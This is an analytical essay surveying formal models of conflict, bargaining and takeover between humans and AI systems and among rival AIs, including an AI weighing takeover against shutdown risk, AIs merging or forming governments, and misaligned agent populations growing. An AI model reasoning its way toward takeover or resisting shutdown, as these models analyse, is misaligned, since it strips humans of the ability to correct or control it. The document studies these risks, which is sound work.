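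The simplest joint aim for two AIs is a weighted sum, *w·U_A + (1 − w)·U_B*, where *U_A* and *U_B* are their utility functions and *w*, between 0 and 1, reflects A's bargaining power. Suppose A gets a share *x* of some resources and B gets the rest. If both have diminishing returns, with utilities ln *x* and ln(1 − *x*), the sum is greatest when *w/x* = (1 − *w*)/(1 − *x*), so *x* = *w*. An AI with a weight of 0.6 gets 60% of the resources.

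Without diminishing returns, the formula can leave the weaker AI with nothing. If the utilities are *x* and 1 − *x*, any weight above one half on A's utility gives everything to A. B would refuse to merge on those terms, and the two would have to agree on a fixed division or a lottery instead.

The AIs would also have to agree on how much each gets. Suppose AI A has a 60% chance of winning a war against AI B, and the war would destroy a tenth of the resources. A can then expect 54% of the original resources from fighting, and B can expect 36%. If they value resources in proportion to the amount, both do better with any peaceful division that gives A between 54% and 64%. The calculation doesn't determine which division in that range they would choose, and each AI can try to improve its share with threats.

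After that, each has to check that the new AI has the agreed goal. They can't read a neural network's weights line by line as they could ordinary software, and A might use the training data to plant a hidden preference for itself. Better tools for inspecting AIs would help, but if humans had the same tools, they could use them to find misaligned AIs before any merger.

Today's AIs cannot merge in this way. Their ability to make binding agreements will probably improve gradually, which would give humans some time to respond. But gradual improvement can still end in a sudden event, as when people who have complained about a government for years all join a revolution in the same week.

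Merging would also weaken one hope for human safety. Hanson suggested that humans could live in a kind of retirement among much stronger AIs, because the AIs would keep the peace among themselves with the same law they used with humans. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* replies that AIs able to merge would not need law among themselves. The post also warns that an AI that lets humans shut it down or alter it could not merge with one that does not. Safe AIs might then be left out of the strongest coalition, though this would give them a reason to help humans resist it.

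### An AI government

Humans with different goals often cooperate under a government, and Goldstein thinks AIs could build one gradually. They might begin with labor strikes at companies that employ AIs. Later they could pool money for research that benefits all AIs, hold online votes and pay for a police force to protect ordinary AIs from rogue humans and AIs. If that force became strong enough to resist a small state, the AIs could collect taxes from one another and punish those who refused to pay. Digital banking and cryptocurrencies would let them hold the money without help from a human government, and cyberattacks could serve as sanctions. Very large AI corporations might also become this powerful.

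This would solve the free-rider problem once it was complete, because a government can make its members contribute. Reaching that stage is harder, because taxes can't be enforced until there is money for a police force, so the first contributions have to be voluntary. Human states often began with a conqueror who already had soldiers, and a group of AIs might likewise need one strong founder. The early steps are no longer pure speculation, since AI agents organised themselves into a swarm in July 2026.

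Humans would probably see much of this happening, since a strike is public and a police force that answers to AIs would alarm most governments. This route therefore seems less likely than a secret plot among copies to end in a surprise takeover. The danger is that each step may look reasonable. Companies might welcome an AI force that stopped rogue agents, and many might depend on it by the time it could threaten a state.

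Goldstein also argues that AIs would not need a state to fight a war. They might take part in a civil war, as an ethnic group might, and even poorly coordinated AIs could fight as guerrillas. Countries with weak political institutions would be especially vulnerable, and an AI victory in one of them could produce an AI state. Such a war might kill many people even if AIs elsewhere took no part in it. Goldstein thinks AIs held as slaves would have a strong incentive to rebel, and he would consider giving AIs citizenship or a democratic state of their own to make war less likely.

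### Groups that become agents

The remaining possibility is that a system of limited AIs becomes a capable agent even if none of its members is one. Drexler expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each with a limited task such as translating a text or designing a part. Together, the services could do almost anything, including developing new services. He objected to the common assumption that such a system must act like one agent with one utility function, and called the case for that assumption "extraordinarily weak".

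One of his reasons is that there is no standard way to combine the preferences of several agents. Suppose three AIs vote on plans X, Y and Z. The first prefers X to Y to Z, the second Y to Z to X, and the third Z to X to Y. Each has consistent preferences, but a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. No utility function can describe the group's preferences, because it would have to give X a higher number than X.

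Drexler also noted that a user can consult one service and then ask its competitor, which is impossible if the two are a single agent. But he did not think a system of services was inherently safe, because someone could assemble the services into a single powerful agent, and competition might produce one by accident.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind take that second possibility further. They define AGI as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. In their "patchwork AGI", a network of agents has this ability although no single agent does. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might have a second find news and company filings, a third extract the revenue figures and a fourth run code that identifies trends. The first agent then combines the results.

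Tomašev and colleagues expect networks of specialized AI agents partly because businesses won't pay for the best model when a cheaper specialist is good enough. The agents would also work well together, because one coordinator can deal with every member directly, with fewer layers of management than a human firm needs. If the members are copies of one base model, their goals may conflict less. Such a network could emerge gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinator. People might miss it, since there would be no single new model to test. They suggest watching for groups that regularly solve problems no single member could, and for clusters of agents that keep exchanging large amounts of information. The case that a network will arrive before a single general model becomes weaker as single models become cheaper and more general.

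The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can hold beliefs and aims different from those of its members. Imagine an automated firm that will buy a competitor only if the price is low and the purchase is legal. One of its three agents believes both conditions are met, the second believes only that the price is low, and the third believes only that the purchase is legal. If the agents vote on whether to buy, the proposal fails by two to one. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass by two to one and the firm buys. The firm then acts on the judgement that both conditions are met, which two of its three agents reject.

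A patchwork of AI systems can have great abilities without an overall plan, just as the world economy builds aircraft that no single person could build. A network with a coordinator is more dangerous because the coordinator can supply a plan. If the coordinator's goals were misaligned, thousands of harmless specialists might carry out small parts of a catastrophe without recognising it. Humans could stop such a system by shutting down the coordinator, if they found it in time and no other agent could take its place.

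### Does the structure of the AI side matter?

Goldstein's claim that the game matters more than the players reflects the realist tradition in international relations, which explains wars by relative power and incentives. He seems to be right about some causes of war. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities and civilians, but AIs may have neither, however many of them there are.

However, a bargaining model requires more of the AI side than the single set of goals and single estimate of a unitary actor. The AI side must also be able to accept an offer for all its members and stop them from breaking the agreement, and humans must be unable to gain by dealing with the members separately. States meet these conditions fairly well because they have armies under command and governments that can sign treaties, but AIs may have nothing similar.

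Suppose five equally strong AIs together have a 50% chance of winning a war for 100 units of resources, at a cost to them of 10. They expect 40 units from fighting, or 8 each, so a single AI in their place would want at least 40 to keep the peace. Humans who can deal with them separately might pay two of them 10 each to stay neutral. If the other three would then win only 20% of the time, at the same cost of 10, they expect 10 units between them. Humans can then buy peace for slightly more than 30 units instead of 40, because they can pay some AIs to stay neutral, which isn't possible in a model with one AI.

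Separate AIs can also make peace harder to keep. If the five AIs sign a treaty and each has an independent 10% chance of attacking anyway, there is a 41% chance of at least one attack. A lone attacker would probably lose, so in this example having separate AIs makes fighting more likely but takeover less likely. The death toll would depend on the weapons the attacker could use before the other AIs or humans stopped it.

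Copies that shared a single goal about the world could meet the conditions of the bargaining model at least as well as a state does. An AI government could meet them if it could discipline its members. A market of specialised agents has nobody who can accept an offer or surrender, and if it did great harm, the harm might look more like a financial crash than a war.

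## Models of conflict between humanity and a single AI side

War destroys things that both sides want, so both should usually be better off dividing them peacefully. Fearon gave two main reasons why rational states fight anyway. Each side has private information about its own strength and resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, and the sides may be unable to trust each other to keep a settlement. Goldstein argues that both problems would be unusually severe between humans and AIs.

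### The range of possible deals

Suppose A and B dispute resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, the war destroys a share *d* of the resources, and the winner takes the rest. On average, fighting is worth *p(1 − d)* to A and *(1 − p)(1 − d)* to B. A will accept any share of at least *p(1 − d)*. B will accept any split that leaves it at least *(1 − p)(1 − d)*, so it will concede A a share of up to *1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)*, which equals *p(1 − d) + d*. Both prefer any share between these limits to war, and the range has width *d*.

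If an AI has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the disputed resources, each side can expect fighting to yield 40% of the original total. The AI would accept any share above 40%, and humans would concede up to 60%. A stronger AI gets more, but its strength alone doesn't cause a war. With a 90% chance of winning, it would demand at least 72%, and humans would concede up to 92%. Peace could therefore still be very bad for humans, who might keep only 8% of the resources.

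The model also gives defeat a value of zero, although most people would think extinction much worse than poverty. If humans valued extinction at −1, an even chance of winning would make war worth −0.1, so they would rather surrender everything and live. Fear of extinction makes a deal easier to reach, but it also lets the AI demand more.

### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose the AI thinks it has a chance *a* of winning, while humans put the AI's chance at *h*. The AI demands at least *a(1 − d)*, and humans concede at most *h(1 − d) + d*. No deal exists if the demand exceeds the largest concession, which happens when

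*a − h > d/(1 − d)*.

With *d* = 0.2, the threshold is 0.25. If the AI thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and humans think it has a 40% chance, the AI wants at least 0.56 and humans offer at most 0.52, so they fight. If the AI's estimate were 60%, they could settle on a share for the AI between 0.48 and 0.52.

The more destructive a war would be, the more the two sides can disagree about their odds of winning and still reach a deal. If a war would destroy half of everything, no disagreement about the odds can rule out a deal. If it would destroy only 5%, a gap of six percentage points between their estimates is enough to rule one out. An AI that could win with little destruction by disabling computers might therefore be harder to make peace with than one that would have to start a nuclear war.

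Goldstein gives several reasons to expect humans and an AI to disagree about who would win a war. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's test scores into a chance of winning, there has been no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from, and both sides would have reasons to bluff. An AI could show that humans had underestimated its strength by demonstrating a cyberweapon, but humans would then fix the flaw that the weapon used.

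Uncertainty alone does not cause a war if both sides agree on the odds. But Goldstein expects AIs to analyse evidence differently from humans, and he thinks many people will be overconfident because they can't imagine a disobedient AI. In the example above, people who were certain of victory would offer an AI no more than 0.2, and an AI that put its chance of winning above 25% would refuse.

Models that assume a united AI side leave out another likely source of disagreement, which is whether the AIs would stay united. Suppose the AIs would have a 60% chance of winning if they all fought together but only 20% if half of them stayed out. If the AIs know they will stay together while humans expect half to stay out, the two sides' estimates will differ by 40 percentage points, well above the threshold, even if everyone agrees about what each AI can do. Leaving out this cause of war may make war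 look less likely than it is.

### When the balance of power shifts

A deal can also fail because one side will soon be much stronger. Suppose 100 units are at stake this year and another 100 next year. The winner of a war this year would get both, minus a fifth destroyed in the fighting. The AI has a 10% chance of winning now but will have an 80% chance next year. Humans can expect 0.9 × 160 = 144 units from fighting now. If they wait, they can get at most 100 this year and 36 next year, because the AI could then expect 0.8 × 80 = 64 from fighting and would not accept less. That total of 136 is less than 144, so humans would do better to attack now even if the AI offers them everything this year.

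Both sides would do better if the AI could commit to giving humans 60 units next year, but humans know it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was strong. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 40%, humans could count on at least 48 units next year. The AI could then keep the peace by giving them most of this year's resources.

Goldstein's argument is consistent with Powell (2006), who found that large, rapid shifts in power may cause bargaining to break down. Goldstein expects such shifts because developers keep adding data and computing power, because new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and because AIs may improve themselves. A human precedent is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, meant to stop Iraq from getting the bomb. Goldstein proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities. The cap would have to limit the number of copies as well as the ability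 of each one, since a side can grow stronger by adding members.

Some deals would themselves shift power. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation, as do humans who let an AI improve itself. An off-switch is also hard to divide, because it either works or it doesn't. Fearon thought that there might be no possible deal over a prize that can't be divided, but Powell argued that acceptable deals still exist. For example, the two sides could draw lots for control of the switch, though they would need to trust the loser to accept the result.

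### Limits on how a war is fought

Goldstein uses a different game to ask how bad a war would be. If both sides show restraint, each gets 0.4, and if both fight without limits, each gets 0.1. A side that fights without limits against a restrained enemy gets 0.3 and the enemy gets nothing. Each side therefore does best by matching the other. With these numbers, a side should show restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

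Human enemies often settle on a shared limit to their fighting without discussing it. Thomas Schelling pointed out that a shoreline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons can serve as such a limit, because each side expects the other to notice it. Goldstein thinks many of these conventions would be missing in a war with AIs that have no cities or civilians of their own. Their data centres might also be inside human cities, so attacking the AIs would kill many people.

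He suggests creating such limits in advance, for example by publishing a list that matches each human city with a cluster of computers that humans would destroy if the AIs attacked that city. He also proposes giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, so that any fighting could focus on its borders. AIs trained on human writing would at least know the existing conventions, and they would have computers and stored weights to lose. But the list only deters AIs that care about those computers, and if there are several AI sides, one may welcome the destruction of another's cluster.

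### A game in which both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* presents a different model that also leads to war. Two players, "humans" and "AIs", choose at the same time whether to "Attack" or "Ignore" each other. "Attack" means trying to permanently disempower or destroy the other side, including by shutting an AI down or retraining it to have other goals. "Ignore" means leaving the other side alone. Each cell of the payoff matrix gives the humans' payoff first, then the AIs'.

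| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0; 5,000 | 3,000; 3,000 |

If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the AIs ignore humans, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and the same is true for the AIs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

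Salib and Goldstein think current law creates these incentives by treating an AI as the property of the company that made it. A company has good reason to delete an AI that partly pursues its own goals and replace it with a more obedient one, and the police would help if the AI resisted. Knowing this, the AI has a reason to act first. In the bargaining model, the same two sides would settle, because peace is worth 6,000 in total and war only 2,000. They can't settle in the game because neither side has a way to commit to an agreement.

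The paper acknowledges in a footnote that there could be several AGIs, but suggests that treating them as one "may not be a simplification at all". One reason is that copies of the first AGI might share a goal and coordinate. The second is that the first AGI's arrival might discourage investment in others. The second reason looks weaker in late 2026, when several companies have systems of similar strength and all keep investing.

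The order of the payoffs matters, but their exact values do not. If each side depended so heavily on the other that a successful lone attack was worth only 2,500, each would want to ignore an opponent that ignored it. Mutual peace and mutual attack would then both be stable, as in an assurance game, or stag hunt. Totschnig (2025) models humans and AGI this way, according to *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026). The 2026 paper adds that a game with one turn each is too simple, and that AIs currently have no way to respond if humans break an agreement.

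Dependence helps keep the peace only if it is mutual. If an attack was worth only 2,500 to humans but 5,000 to the AIs, the AIs would attack regardless of what humans did, and humans who foresaw this would attack too. A new AI that needs its developer's engineers and chips may therefore lose its reason for peace once it finds other suppliers.

The human side of the game is also less united than the table suggests. As Salib and Goldstein point out, the company gets the benefit of shutting an AI down, but all of humanity may suffer the retaliation. Suppose a shutdown would gain the company 10 units but carry a 2% chance of a disaster in which humanity loses 1,000. Humanity's expected loss is 20, but a company that bears a hundredth of that loss expects to lose only 0.2. The company would go ahead, though a united humanity would not. In this example, assuming a single human player makes conflict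 look less likely than it is.

### Rights as a way out

A right not to be deleted may not be enough to prevent conflict. It would require humans to give up some of what they could take from the AIs, so the AIs might doubt that it would last. Whether the right prevents conflict also depends on the payoffs. If a successful lone attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to transfer more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AIs, and humans would then have less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone.

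Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to destroy humanity would be useless, since no court would survive to enforce it. But courts could enforce small exchanges, such as a new vaccine for some computing time. In the model, each round of trade gives each side 3 units, and either side can end the trade by attacking. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001 units from trade, slightly more than it would gain from a successful attack. The game must have no known last round, because in that round a side would gain more by attacking than by trading.

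The calculation also ignores discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more rounds, but this is true only for very patient AIs. If a gain in the next round is worth *δ* times as much as the same gain now, then endless trade is worth *3/(1 − δ)*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. An AI that trades once a day could discount the future by up to about 20% a year, but one that trades once a month could discount it by only about 0.7%. A small chance that humans will end the trade has the same effect as impatience, and 0.1% per round would be enough to make attacking the better choice. The proposal therefore works best if trades are frequent and large compared with the spoils of war, and nobody knows whether they would be.

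Even when trade is worth more than war, the two sides are in a stag hunt, in which each might attack because it expects the other to. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to an AI, it should trade only if it thinks humans are more than 50% likely to trade too, but if trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak, because giving up control at that stage would show that humans meant to cooperate.

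### When a risk of shutdown makes takeover worthwhile

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, published in January 2026, first models only the AI's decision. The AI earns 1 unit of reward per period, and a unit one period later is worth *γ* times as much to it. If it obeys, humans shut it down with probability *s* in each period. If it takes over, it loses *C* units of reward once, earns nothing in that first period, and is safe from shutdown forever.

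Obedience is worth *1/(1 − γ(1 − s))* to the AI and takeover is worth *γ/(1 − γ) − C*, where *γ* is the AI's discount factor, *s* is the chance of shutdown per period, and *C* is the loss from taking over. With *γ* = 0.99 and *s* = 1%, obedience is worth about 50.25 and takeover is worth 99 − *C*, so takeover is better if *C* is less than about 48.75 periods' worth of reward. If *C* is zero, any AI with *γ* above *1/(1 + √s)* does better by taking over. That threshold is about 0.91 when *s* is 1%. An AI with *γ* = 0.5 would not take over even if it faced a 50% chance of shutdown in every period.

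The paper then adds a human authority that knows the AI's incentives. If the AI would lose nothing by taking over, humans should shut it down first, and no stable peace exists. If it would lose something, both sides can leave each other alone. The paper allows for an aligned AI by making *C* very large. Humans could also remove the incentive by promising never to shut the AI down, since obedience would then be worth 100 and takeover at most 99. But the AI would have to believe the promise, and humans would give up their main safeguard.

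This result depends largely on the assumption that a takeover always succeeds. If it instead succeeds with probability *w*, and the AI is deleted if it fails, takeover is worth only 99*w* even at no cost. The far-sighted AI should then try it only if *w* is above about 51%. An AI with a one-in-ten chance would do better to obey. But if it expected its chances to improve, it might wait and attack later, which would make early conflict less likely and later conflict more dangerous.

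### What the models need

The models share several simplifications, though they differ about the AI's power.

| | Bargaining model | Salib and Goldstein's game | Confrontation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI side** | One party that can make a deal | One player | One agent |
| **Human side** | One party that can make a deal | One player | A fixed chance of shutdown, then one authority |
| **Rational play** | Each side compares war with the best deal | Each side chooses its best reply | The AI maximises discounted reward |
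| **AI's power** | Roughly human level | Able to do great harm, but could lose | Enough to make takeover certain |

Goldstein's model stops being useful when one side is overwhelmingly stronger, because conflict destroys less. If an AI has a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy 1% of the resources, it will demand at least about 98% of them, and humans will concede up to about 99%. Both sides would still accept some deals, but peace saves only 1% of the resources, and the AI might use more than that to negotiate with humans and monitor them. A disagreement of slightly more than one percentage point about the odds would also rule out a deal.

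These models therefore say least about one dominant system. They fit a group of AIs that act as one but could still lose.

Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it lost its reasons for peace. One such reason is comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do either research worth 1,000 units or 10 repairs, while a human can do one repair. The AI gives up 100 units of research for each repair it does, so it gains by paying a human anything less than that. If its research becomes ten times as valuable, it can pay up to ten times as much and still gain. But the argument fails if the land and energy that keep the human alive for that hour would earn the AI more than the repair saves. Humans could also make war more damaging to AIs, for example with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. Losing that production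 would hurt AIs more than people, but the system would not deter an AI that could disable it first.

### Deals with part of the AI side

If humans pay some AIs to stay neutral, those AIs have to believe that humans will not turn on them next. Suppose two AIs together have a 50% chance of beating humans, but either alone would have only 5%. If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, the two together can demand at least 40% of the original total, or 20% each. If one stands aside while humans destroy the other, humans can later offer the survivor as little as 4%. An AI asked to stay neutral would therefore want payment in advance, or something it could use to defend itself.

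Separate deals lower the risk of takeover if humans have a record of keeping them. Their effect on the risk of war is undetermined. They can prevent a war by removing enough AIs from the conflict, but humans who have made deals with the strongest AIs may be more willing to attack the rest.

Rival AIs also change the decision about takeover. In the threshold example, suppose other AIs add a separate 1% chance per period of destroying the AI, whether or not it defeats humans. The most reward it should give up for a takeover falls from 48.75 to about 16 periods' worth, because defeating humans no longer makes it safe. Each AI then has less reason to attack, but there are more AIs that might. The paper on the confrontation question conjectures that if even one of several AGIs would lose nothing by seizing power, the others may be drawn into conflict. It doesn't prove this or model rivals that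 might stop the attacker. The models of competing AIs, including those in which one follows another after a delay, address such rivals more directly.

### Human factions with AI allies

A government that was losing a war, or a company about to lose control of its AI to the state, might ally with an AI rather than accept defeat. An AI with a 20% chance of winning against a united humanity might have a 55% chance with the help of a country that has its own army and power stations. This need not cause a war if everyone knows about the alliance, since the AI and its allies could demand a larger share without fighting. But such alliances would probably form in secret, which causes the two sides to disagree about the odds. If the rest of humanity found out while the alliance was still forming, they would have a reason to attack before it grew stronger.

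Divisions among humans can even create a conflict with an AI that did not want one. The paper on the confrontation question describes rival factions bidding for an AGI's loyalty, so an AGI with no reason to fight humanity as a whole might gain by helping one faction against another.

Human allies therefore raise the chance that the AI's side wins, and probably also the risk of war. Their effect on the war's severity is less clear. An AI that needs its allies has to keep them alive, and the enemy could threaten their cities and civilians, which would restore some of the missing limits on war. But the AI might abandon its allies once it could run the power stations itself. They would then face the same problem as the humans in the two-round example, with a partner that grows stronger each year and cannot promise to stay loyal.

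### Agreements that nobody can enforce on every AI

Today's models could not sign a treaty that would bind a model another company trains next year. Even an AI government, if one formed, might not control AIs running on hidden computers. If a treaty covers only some AIs, humans must decide how to respond when an AI outside it attacks. If humans punish all AIs, the peaceful ones have a reason to police the others, but they lose everything when their policing fails, so they may decide to attack first. If humans punish only the attacker, peace with the rest can continue, as long as humans can tell which AI was responsible.

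Salib and Goldstein's proposal depends less on a general treaty, because a court can enforce a contract against one AI at a time. One broken contract need not end trade with every other AI, whereas an attack in their two-player game ends all trade. But they warn that the incentives might fail if AIs could copy themselves without oversight and coordinate easily with the copies. A million copies could each keep their contracts until they were strong enough to break them all on the same day.

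The lack of a general enforcer probably makes small attacks more likely. Its effect on the risk of a large war is unclear, because it stops the AIs from keeping a treaty but may also stop them from fighting together.

AIs might also be able to make binding promises in ways that humans can't. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) models two AIs that can each commit to a program that decides how it will bargain, and can show the other what it has committed to. If an AI could do the same with humans, it might prove that it would still give them 60 units after it became stronger, which would remove the reason for a preventive war. Humans would need tools to check the promise, and the AI would have to be unable to undo it later. The ability to make binding commitments can also cause conflict. If one AI commits to taking at least 50% and the other to taking at least 70%, they may fight even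 though both would have preferred a compromise.

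## Models of rival AIs and growing AI populations

The models of conflict with humanity treat the AI side as one player. In three other models, the result can depend on the number of AIs or how closely they cooperate. One covers a fight between rival AIs, another the growth of a population of cooperating agents, and the last the evolution of AIs that depend on humans.

### A race between attack and defence

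The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how likely it is that a single AI will end up shaping the future, which they call the polarity problem. Goldstein also wrote the bargaining model. Here they use "AGI" only for systems that plan strategically and seek power, and they assume that these systems will improve themselves if they can.

The model has two AGIs on the same path, one behind the other. Each goes through a takeoff, which begins when the AGI is created and ends when it is pursuing its own goals and can plan an attack or a defence. The leader then prepares an attack and the follower prepares a defence. An attack permanently disables a rival that has not finished its defence, but a finished defence stops every attack.

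Let *T* be the length of the takeoff, *L* the follower's lag, *A* the time needed for an attack and *D* the time needed for a defence. Counting from the start of its own takeoff, the leader can strike after *T + A*, and the follower is safe after *L + T + D*. The leader therefore wins if

*T + A < L + T + D*, or *A < L + D*.

Takeoff time doesn't affect which AI wins, because it delays both equally. A ten-day takeoff has the same winner as a ten-year one if the other three times stay the same.

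The lag between a leading AI and a follower may not stay the same. Suppose an attack takes 20 days, a defence takes 10 and the follower is 15 days behind. The leader wins because its attack takes 20 days and the follower needs 25 to be safe. If the follower copies some of the leader's methods and finishes its takeoff six days faster, it is safe after 19 days and survives.

Bostrom argued that a takeoff that starts slowly and then speeds up would widen the gap between projects. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that a wider gap makes no difference in their model, where a finished defence holds against an attacker of any strength. They accept that the gap could matter if relative strength affected who won. If the leader's chance of winning equalled its share of the two AIs' combined capability, a leader twice as capable as its rival would win 67% of the time, and one eight times as capable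 would win 89%. This assumption seems closer to real conflict, since a weaker AI may not foresee every attack a stronger one can invent.

The speed at which the AIs work affects who wins, even in the simple model. If an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the follower is 51 days behind, the leader wins by one day. If both AIs have fewer resources and need 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days but the follower is safe after 126. If both work twice as fast, the attack takes 50 days and the follower needs 76, so the leader wins by 26 days. A lag of a few months, like the measured gaps between public models, would be decisive if attacks took only days.

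### Two estimates, 92% and 0.3%

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assign probabilities to their possible orderings. In their example, the lag is probably months, attacks and defences take days, and a defence takes about half as long as an attack.

| Longest to shortest | Probability | Leader wins? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
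| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Only if lag plus defence exceeds attack |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Only if lag plus defence exceeds attack |

The first four rows add up to 0.92, which is a lower bound on the leader's chance of winning because the leader might also win in the last two cases. But 0.90 of that comes from the two rows with the longest lag, so the result follows mostly from the guess that the lag is months and an attack takes days.

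A second set of guesses gives almost the opposite result. The lag (*L*) averages 15 days with a standard deviation of 3, an attack (*A*) averages 30 with a standard deviation of 3, and a defence (*D*) averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1. (The paper gives no units, but days fit.) All three are normally distributed, and the calculation treats them as independent. The leader's margin, *L + D − A*, averages 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 days. Its variance is 9 + 1 + 9 = 19, so its standard deviation is about 4.36. The leader wins only if the margin is above zero, which is 2.75 standard deviations above the average and has a probability of about 0.003.

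The figure is that small only if each time is known to within a few days. If all three standard deviations were three times as large, the leader's chance would be about 18%. That 18% is rough, because distributions that wide include some negative times, which are impossible.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards the leader, partly because attackers often have the advantage in cybersecurity. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in. If the attacker and the defender each find one at random, the defender is safe only if they find the same one, which has a 1% chance. If each finds 99, the chance is still 1%, because the flaw the defender missed has to be the one the attacker missed too. If both find all 100, the defender is always safe. More investment may therefore favour the defender eventually, but perhaps only once it can find nearly every flaw.

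### When the AIs can choose what to do

In the simplest version of the model, the leader always attacks and the follower always defends. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let each AI weigh the outcomes. Suppose winning is worth 100 to the leader, leaving its rival alone is worth 60 and a failed attack is worth 20. The leader should attack if its chance of success is above 50%. If its chance is 92%, only a failed attack worth less than −400 would deter it. Sanctions or retaliation would therefore have to be very severe to deter a confident leader. The follower almost always defends, because being disabled is far worse than spending some resources on a defence it may not need.

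Little changes if both AIs can choose to attack, defend or do neither. The follower's attack works only if *A + L < D*, and the leader may strike first.

Uncertainty about who is ahead has a larger effect. With an attack time of 20 days, a defence time of 10 days and a lag of 15 days, an AI that knows it is ahead expects to win. If it thinks it has only a 50% chance of being ahead, it expects to win at most half the time, and preparing an attack leaves it exposed if its rival is ahead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that AIs with this uncertainty are more likely to defend.

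More rivals also make it harder for one AI to prevail. A leader with an independent 92% chance of beating each of nine rivals has a 47% chance of beating them all, and it has to divide its resources between nine attacks. But if all nine run the same software with the same flaws, one attack might work on all of them, and the chance could stay close to 92%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore favour a variety of AIs, though they warn that variety could make it harder to align them all using one method. They also warn that more AGI projects would make it harder for humanity to catch dangerous systems or to agree not to build AGI.

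One of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's recommendations depends heavily on the assumption that AIs can't bargain. They suggest giving each AI less information about its opponents' capabilities, since an uncertain leader is less likely to attack. But in the bargaining model, hidden information about strength is a cause of war. They acknowledge this tension and explain that sharing information prevents war only if the parties can make bargains and keep them. They doubt that AIs could, because a leader that kept growing stronger could break its promises later. If trade gave the leader a lasting reason to keep its promises, however, more AIs would survive, and secrecy might do more harm than good.

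### One AI or ten

The lag-attack-defence model estimates whether one AI will defeat its rivals, but not whether humans will survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not recommend it for wars between AIs and humans, because humans have no takeoff or lag in the relevant sense and because such a war would look more like a conventional war than like hacking.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a thought experiment to compare the safety of a single dominant AGI with that of a large population of AGIs. Suppose each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population survives, about 10% of its members will be aligned and can advocate for humanity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that the large population is safer.

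This depends on how many aligned AIs it takes to protect humanity. With ten AIs whose alignment is independent, the chances are as follows.

| Aligned AIs needed | Chance of having enough |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 65% |
| 2 of 10 | 26% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.2% |

Ten AIs are safer than one if one or two aligned AIs are enough, and more dangerous if three or more are needed. In a larger population, safety depends more sharply on how many are needed. With 100 AIs, there is a 98% chance that at least 5 are aligned but only a 0.2% chance that at least 20 are. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that humanity could have influence even with few aligned AIs, as small states do in coalitions. That is plausible if the misaligned AIs compete for allies, but if they act together, they outnumber the aligned AIs nine to one.

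If the ten AIs were either all aligned or all misaligned, as might happen if they were built in the same way, humanity would again have a 10% chance, with the added risk that the AIs fight one another. If safety measures slow aligned AIs down, they may also be less likely to win a struggle for dominance, so the chance that the winner is aligned could be below 10%.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a long war among AIs could kill humans as bystanders, and that this might make it better to gamble on a single AI. If one aligned AI in ten would otherwise be enough to protect humans, the risk of a war that kills everyone would have to exceed about 85% to cancel the benefit of having multiple AIs. If two are needed, the threshold is 62%. Because these thresholds are high, the more serious doubts are whether the AIs' values are really independent and whether a small aligned minority could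 protect anyone. Even if some humans survived a war, the multipolar outcome could be much worse than the word "survival" suggests.

### When a population of agents can grow

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population of misaligned agents that are all on the same side. The agents try to add new members while humans shut some of them down. Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) also borrowed from ecology in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, deriving three indicators of risk from models of populations and ecosystems.

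Let *N* be the number of agents. In each period of length *τ*, every agent makes its own attempt to add members, which succeeds with probability *q* and then adds *κ* members on average. Over the same period, the population loses a fraction *μ* of its members. Its expected size changes according to

*τ · dN/dt = N(κq − μ)*.

The population grows if the success rate *q* is above *μ/κ* and shrinks if it is below. If *κ* = 0.5 and *μ* = 0.1, the critical success rate is 20%. At a 19% success rate, a population of ten agents would shrink, and so would a population of ten thousand, because gains and losses both increase in proportion to population size.

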